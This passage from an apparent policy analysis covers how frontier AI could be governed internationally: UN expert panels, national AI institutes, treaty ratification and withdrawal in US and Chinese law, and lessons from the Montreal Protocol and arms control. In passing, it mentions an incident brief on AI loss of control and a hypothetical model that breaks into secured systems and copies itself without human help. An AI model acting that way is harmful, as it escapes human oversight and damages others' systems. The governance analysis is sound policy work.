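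The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief found that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel's latest publication appears to be a brief on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, which the UN Innovation Network listed on 20 November in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

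The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss the panel's report. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and its two co-chairs wrote a summary that no government has to accept. One of them, Rein Tammsaar, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars reviewed the participants' statements for EJIL: Talk!, found very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The scholars thought access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

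The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), these understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, which would give governments that dislike the panel's findings an early chance to close it down.

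On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and deals only with general-purpose AI and its risks. Governments commissioned it at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the report and leads its team of independent writers. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

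The latest full edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society. It reports that evidence is missing on some important points. For example, there is not yet enough data to tell whether AI has helped cyberattackers or defenders more, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. No treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to act on the report, and the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

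### National AI security institutes

National institutes can test models themselves, whereas the international panels mostly assess other people's research. Britain founded the first national institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of a government department and employs its own researchers, who test frontier models with the developers' agreement. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It has no statutory power to see a model that a company wants to keep private or to stop a release.

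The American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed. In October CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. One of them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to assess the risks before a training run and start only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied, which leaves the decision with the developer.

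Governments can still achieve a lot by asking. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI was probably more willing to agree because the government had just used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The Montreal Protocol: experts report and the parties vote

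The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined it. The parties must review the limits at least every four years in light of expert assessments. Three panels prepare these assessments, one each for atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

The parties can then adjust the limits under Article 2(9). The Protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment. Under a 1990 amendment, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, the new limit binds all of them, including those that voted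 against it, without another round of ratification by their parliaments.

This procedure has worked well. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have reached every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of being outvoted gives governments more reason to compromise.

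An adjustment can only change the figures for chemicals the Protocol already lists. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

### Codex: a voluntary standard with a trade agreement behind it

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards. Expert committees assess, for example, how much of a veterinary drug can safely remain in meat, and a commission of governments then adopts a standard. Countries don't have to follow the standard, but since 1995 a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety has presumed that import rules conforming to Codex are lawful. A government that wants a stricter rule must support it with a scientific assessment of the risk.

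In 1995 the Codex commission adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Union kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. Its Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment, although it also said that Codex standards were not themselves binding. When the EU still kept the ban, the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against about $117 million of European exports a year.

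A similar arrangement for AI could protect a country that barred models that failed an international safety test. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that developers should have to agree to a set of AI security principles before gaining market access, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. WTO backing would make such a condition easier to defend, but it would not oblige the United States or China to adopt the test at home, and any country with a stricter rule would have to justify it. Codex is therefore a better model for rules on selling AI than for a cap on training.

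### A statute that makes release depend on an evaluator

A legislature can forbid a company to sell a product until an evaluator has approved it. In the European Union, for instance, a manufacturer can't sell a pacemaker until an independent "notified body" has certified it.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would apply this idea to frontier models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but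 could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the NSA had too few staff, it could therefore miss the deadline and lose the power to bind the developer. The bill would also not stop a company from training the model or, apparently, from using it internally.

Current American policy is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework for testing these models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

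### A worked example: lowering a compute threshold

Suppose a frontier AI treaty copies the Montreal procedure. It caps training runs at 10^27 operations, creates a scientific panel and lets the parties lower the cap. The panel then reports that a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations can break into well-protected computer systems and copy itself to them without human help.

The process could fail before the panel reports anything. The company or its government might refuse to let the panel test the model, and the experts might disagree about whether a test in a simulated network proves much about real ones. If governments also had to approve the summary line by line, as they do for the UN's climate panel, one determined government could weaken the crucial sentence.

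If each state had one vote and 150 states voted, a two-thirds majority of 100 could lower the cap over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country is likely to join a treaty on those terms. The original Montreal Protocol addressed this by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An equivalent rule for AI might count computing power. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). If the rule used those shares, the United States could block any adjustment alone, but China could not block one that the United States and enough other states supported.

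If the vote succeeds, the delay still matters. Six months' notice and six months before the change takes effect add up to at least a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed for the dangerous model after 12 months would be

4 × 10^26 × 2^(−12/8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

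A new cap of 4 × 10^26 would therefore be nearly three times too high on the day it took effect. The parties would have to set the cap well below the panel's figure and keep lowering it, or let the panel lower it automatically between meetings. The cap would not affect the model that prompted the report, because the company has already trained it. If developers reached the same ability by giving a smaller model more computing time for each answer, the parties would probably need an amendment, which any state could decline to accept.

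Each government also has to apply the new cap at home. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its own schedule when the parties tighten theirs. An American statute on AI would need a similar clause, or Congress would have to act after every vote. A government unwilling to accept the new cap could also leave the treaty. The Montreal Protocol allows withdrawal on a year's notice, but governments have had little reason to use it, partly because industry developed substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, whereas a company that wants a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute.

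### The case against relying on experts

Critics worry that the AI industry will capture the bodies that assess it. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Without them, the panel would lose people who know how companies build these models. Four members can't push a finding through, but they might be able to block one. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, has said that the panel included findings only if they had broad scientific consensus.

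Capture is a greater danger when a company pays its own evaluator. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body it paid, certified its quality controls. A publicly funded evaluator avoids that conflict, but a government can cut its funding or pressure its staff. Critics of CAISI fear such pressure because its officials now report informally to an office of the White House. Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

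When governments set up the UN panel, they disagreed about how much political influence they should have over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in his Council on Foreign Relations article that his side wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries firmly opposed any such influence. The panel's findings therefore need no government's approval, which lets it work faster and speak more bluntly. But governments can disown those findings more easily than the climate panel's summaries, which they approve.

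Consensus also takes time. The climate panel needs six to seven years for each round of reports. The UN's AI panel reports every year and published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI disclosed its own role. But Oweke points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. If a treaty made a training cap depend on a brief, the states with the most to lose would have good reason to insist on a longer review.

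The hardest problem is access to the companies' unreleased models. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A law can compel a company to open its models to inspectors, as Gottheimer's bill would for the NSA. But an intelligence agency might keep secret the details of any dangerous capability it found, and an international panel meant to assess that country's companies could then know less than its government.

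## How a treaty comes to bind states and companies

A treaty could give legal force to an expert panel's findings or cap training directly, but only for the states that join it. The main rules on making and leaving treaties come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). China joined the convention in 1997. The United States has never ratified it but accepts most of its important rules as customary law.

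### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators settle the text, and governments then sign it. For most major treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms, but gives its government time to get whatever approval its constitution requires. The government then ratifies the treaty by formally telling the other states that it consents to be bound. The treaty enters into force, and binds the states that have ratified it, when it meets the conditions in its text, usually a minimum number of ratifications.

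A treaty's conditions for entry into force can keep it from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force. If a frontier AI treaty required both countries to ratify it, either could block it. If it took effect without them, most of the leading developers would be outside its limits.

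A signature has some legal effect before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. If a government signed a cap on training and then encouraged its companies to finish larger runs before the cap applied, the other signatories could argue that it had broken this rule. But a state can escape the duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

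Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to carry it out in good faith, and Article 27 prevents them from using their own law as an excuse. If Congress refused to pass a statute that a treaty required, the United States would still be in breach.

A cap agreed between the United States and China would not bind France, where Mistral builds its models. The parties could still pressure other states by refusing to sell them chips, much as the Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states that have not joined.

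### Treaties and political commitments

Governments also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding, known as political commitments. A government that breaks one may lose trust but does not violate international law. Whatever a document's title, lawyers judge whether it is binding by looking for evidence that the governments meant to create legal duties, such as the word "shall" instead of "should" or a clause on ratification. In 1994 the ICJ held that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement by signing the minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to.

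When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. An oral agreement can bind states, but without a text it would be hard to prove that either leader meant to accept a legal duty.

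Congress might not even receive a record of such an understanding. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to report binding agreements to Congress and, since a 2022 amendment, significant non-binding ones too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but may not require this for non-binding ones. The act also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which could easily include one on military AI. Auditors found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were reported late, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

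A president can make a political commitment quickly because it needs nobody's approval, and the next president can drop it at once for the same reason.

### Three ways for the United States to join

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. In the Constitution, it means an agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. That is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. With their expected 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favor.

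The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. One of the 28 it attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 bars international inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. A similar condition on an AI treaty might keep inspectors from taking a copy of an American model out of the country.

Treaties in this narrow sense have made up less than 7% of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Most of the others rest at least partly on a statute, which needs only a majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers this way in 1972, by joint resolution. For an AI agreement in 2027, the Democrats would need the votes of four Republican senators to pass a statute,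 instead of 11 to approve a treaty. According to a Justice Department opinion, Congress can also pass a statute authorising the President to substantially modify duties under an earlier treaty, including one on arms control. A cap that had needed 67 votes in the Senate could therefore be easier to loosen than to adopt, provided the other parties agreed.

A president can also conclude some binding agreements alone. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that settled financial claims against foreign governments, as in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the deal that freed American hostages in Iran. It is unclear how much further the power extends. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains that judges usually look first at what Congress has done. The president's power is strongest if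 Congress has authorised the action and weakest if Congress has forbidden it. If Congress has been silent, the outcome is hard to predict.

### Would a cap on AI training limit "armaments"?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, provides that no action under it "or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. The provision covered any limit on armaments until Congress added the words about military significance in 1994.

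Whether it covers AI models depends mainly on the word "armaments", which the act does not define. The act's definition of arms control refers to "armaments of all kinds", which favors a broad reading. But a section on reporting lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that a technology is not an armament merely because soldiers could use it. That same item also includes "weapons systems", which are surely armaments, so the list does not cleanly separate armaments from other things.

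A cap on commercial training runs probably falls outside the provision, because the models belong to companies and the act protects the armaments "of the United States". The case for including such a cap gets stronger if it also applies to models built for the Pentagon, or if the military comes to depend on commercial models for hacking or choosing targets. The cap would then restrict what American forces can do, which most people would consider militarily significant.

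A similar question came up in 2015, when the United States and China were discussing a promise not to be the first to attack each other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. Opinio Juris' *Does President Obama Have to Send the “Cyber Arms Control” Agreement* (2015) argued that such a promise would resemble traditional arms control and might have to go to the Senate. One reader replied that he had expected a political commitment, which would not have to go to the Senate.

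A president who wanted to act alone on AI could make the same choice, because a political commitment does not legally "obligate" the United States. He could also point out that the provision covers actions under a statute and claim to be acting under the Constitution instead. Anyone suing to stop him would first have to establish standing and overcome the political-question doctrine. The provision therefore restrains a president mostly by giving his opponents in Congress a good argument.

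### How a state's duty reaches a company

A treaty's cap on training would reach OpenAI only through American law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, works this way. It forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires each state to pass criminal laws imposing the same prohibitions on everyone in its territory and on its citizens abroad.

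Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to people and companies through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act makes it a crime for any person to make, possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by up to life in prison, or by death if somebody dies. Chemical companies must keep records and admit international inspectors, and if a company refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The act came 18 months after ratification, and inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. A frontier developer could train several generations of models in that time, so negotiators might want each country to pass its statute before the treaty takes effect.

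*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned how far such a statute reaches. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had gotten her friend pregnant. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend once burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

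All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly indicated that a law about chemical warfare should cover a local assault, which is normally a matter for the states. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond, but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to pass a law that broad. The majority avoided that question and did not overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. That 1920 ruling on migratory birds allows Congress to carry out a valid treaty by passing laws it might otherwise have no power to pass.

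*Bond* is unlikely to help frontier developers much, because Congress can regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce with or without a treaty. The ruling matters more for how a statute is drafted. If a statute simply copied a treaty's ban on "dangerous AI systems", judges might read the ban narrowly to avoid covering students and small businesses, and a large company could try to use the same reading. A numerical threshold would mostly avoid this problem.

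Without a statute to implement it, a treaty may have no effect inside the United States. The police never told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen sentenced to death in Texas for murder, that he had a right under a treaty to contact his consulate. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States must have its courts reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

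In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. The majority accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with the ICJ's judgment. But the Court read the UN Charter, in which each member state "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, as a promise that governments would act in future, not an instruction to judges. It also held that the President could not turn that promise into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach.

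A president who had ratified a treaty capping AI training but could not get a statute through Congress would be in much the same position as Bush. He could not order OpenAI to comply on the authority of the treaty alone, and would have to find the power in an existing law. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, would not obviously let him stop a company from training a model in the United States.

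### Ratification in China

An effective agreement would need China as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council for that reason. Under a 1990 Chinese law, the government negotiates treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The Communist Party controls both, so the Standing Committee would probably ratify a treaty that China's leaders had signed.

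China's constitution does not say whether treaties automatically become part of domestic law, and the government usually implements them through domestic statutes and regulations. China issued rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, before it had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI cap would also need new rules, because the current measures on generative AI exempt the development of systems that are not offered to the public. China could probably adopt such rules much faster than Congress could pass a statute. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether officials enforced them, since China has no independent courts in which a rival or a campaign group could sue to compel enforcement.

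### Leaving a treaty

Most treaties have a clause on withdrawal. If there is none, the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the party must give 12 months' notice. A serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty.

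Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it both removes an essential basis of their consent and radically transforms their remaining duties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that it might count as such a change if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That argument would be hard to win, because everyone negotiating an AI treaty already worries about this possibility.

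A treaty is safer if it specifies how members can withdraw. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about four months. The members could then respond before an outsider finished building one. But the clause would also let a member announce its departure, build a data center during the notice period and begin a forbidden training run the day after the period ends.

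American law leaves it unclear who can decide to withdraw from a treaty. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave the required year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, because he was recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses. A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court sided with Carter.

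In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices considered it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the case had come too early because Congress as a whole had not opposed the President. With no majority for either reason, the ruling did not establish that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own, but it left Carter free to do so, and later presidents have followed his example. As *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* recounts, the first Trump administration left two treaties with Russia, one banning intermediate-range missiles and one permitting observation flights.

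Justice Powell's opinion in Goldwater v. Carter suggests that Congress would have a better chance of stopping a president from leaving a treaty if it forbade withdrawal beforehand. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty the same way, but no court has tested the NATO law. When Congress required only 120 days' notice before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, the Trump administration ignored the rule and called it unconstitutional.

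An implementing statute gives more reliable protection, because a president cannot repeal it. If the United States left an AI treaty, American developers would still have to obey the statute until Congress changed it, unless Congress had made it depend on the treaty. But the president could weaken enforcement, and the companies would complain that their Chinese competitors no longer faced the same limit.

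### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

One legally binding treaty devoted to AI exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council's 46 members spent two years negotiating the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part in the negotiations.

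The convention requires parties to ensure that activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and have procedures to identify and reduce risks. Each party must also assess for itself whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no limit on compute or capability.

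Several exclusions make it still less useful against frontier development:

- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
- It does not cover national defence at all.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

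The last exception could matter after the summer's break-ins, since a test that ends in the theft of private data arguably interferes with people's rights. But the exception would justify action over the test, not a ban on training.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the duties, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A government could therefore join the convention while requiring little of its AI industry.

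*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified. The Council of Europe explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by its members, and then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU is not a member, so all three member ratifications are still missing. Even if Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan all ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

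The EU has declared that it will use its AI Act to apply the convention to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Developers such as OpenAI and Google would therefore have few if any new duties in the only place that has ratified the convention.

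## What arms control treaties show about limits on a technology

Anyone drafting a limit on frontier AI has to look beyond the Council of Europe's convention for a model, and most of the candidates come from arms control. For more than a century, governments have agreed to limit weapons they could build and often wanted, with very uneven results. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles in three years, but the Soviet Union ran the world's largest germ-weapons programme while the Biological Weapons Convention was in force.

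### Deciding what to count

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. They met in Washington in November 1921 and signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy the following February. The negotiators needed one measure of naval strength and chose displacement, in effect a ship's weight. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

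The parties had to define even a ship's weight. They counted its crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, because counting fuel would have forced a navy that had to cross oceans to give up armour for range.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty stopped its parties from starting new battleships for the rest of the 1920s, apart from two British ones that it expressly allowed. But it set no total for cruisers, only a maximum of 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns for each ship, and navies began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. Ships under 10,000 tons did not count as aircraft carriers, so Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryujo*, to stay under that weight. The parties met again in London in 1930 to close these gaps, but France and Italy refused the new totals for cruisers.

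A cap on training compute would encourage the same behaviour. Developers would train models just under the cap and assign their best engineers to whatever it did not count. Finke still considers the Washington treaty a relative success. It is a useful precedent because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet designed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording covers organisms that nobody could engineer in 1972, but it sets no numerical limit that an inspector could check. A treaty that banned "dangerous" AI systems would likewise cover systems that nobody can build yet, but inspectors would have no number to measure them against.

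### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

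The two governments could check each other's figures rather than trust them. The Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, and each side's inspectors visited all of the other's sites in the first 90 days. Inspectors also watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that the emptied sites had closed. Each side could demand short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

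Up to 30 inspectors could also live beside one former missile factory in each country. The American side particularly wanted this because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk had switched from the banned SS-20 to the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked similar from the outside (National Academies, *A Status Report on INF Inspections*). The American representative on the treaty's commission spoke of a regime of "unparalleled intrusiveness" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded*, 2001).

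The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States first alleged that Russia had broken the treaty in July 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. American officials later said that Russia had tested a new cruise missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. They said that combining the two gave Russia a banned weapon, which Russia denied. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors visiting the old declared sites might well have missed such a weapon.

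### Germ weapons that nobody could inspect

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain had by then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Its draft also banned research and included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's testimony to a congressional committee, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

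At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The aim was to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons using the new techniques of genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Several of the plants were meant to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. At its peak, the programme had between 25,000 and 32,000 staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*.

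In October 1989 the director of one of the main Soviet facilities defected to Britain and described the work, which the treaty had done nothing to expose. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to stop, but Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

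Without inspections, a government that complies with a treaty can't prove that it does. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, and they kept this up until mid-1971. Leitenberg doubts that the lie influenced the Soviet decision. But a Soviet official who believed the lie would have had no way to check it under the Biological Weapons Convention.

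Inspections may not explain the whole difference between the two treaties. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a biological treaty with inspections, so insisting on them could have meant no treaty at all. Biology is also harder to inspect, because a missile has a recognisable shape and no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can produce vaccine one month and anthrax the next. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol partly because it thought the protocol would create a false impression that an international body could verify compliance, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*.

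### Weapons technologies with civilian uses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, rests on a bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. They must also negotiate on disarmament, a duty the ICJ interpreted in 1996. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect help with it.

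Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium. Each state without nuclear weapons reports its holdings to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the records with what they find in the plant. They also install cameras and seals and take samples. They aim to detect in time whether a state has diverted about enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Safeguards don't otherwise restrict how a power company runs its reactors.

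This system depends on what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to more places, but states can choose whether to accept it.

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea left it. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason not to build a bomb.

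Some people propose an "NPT for AI", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The NPT barred countries without nuclear weapons from getting them but let the five that had them keep them. A limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China, which already lead the field, and the NPT has been weakest at restraining its leading powers.

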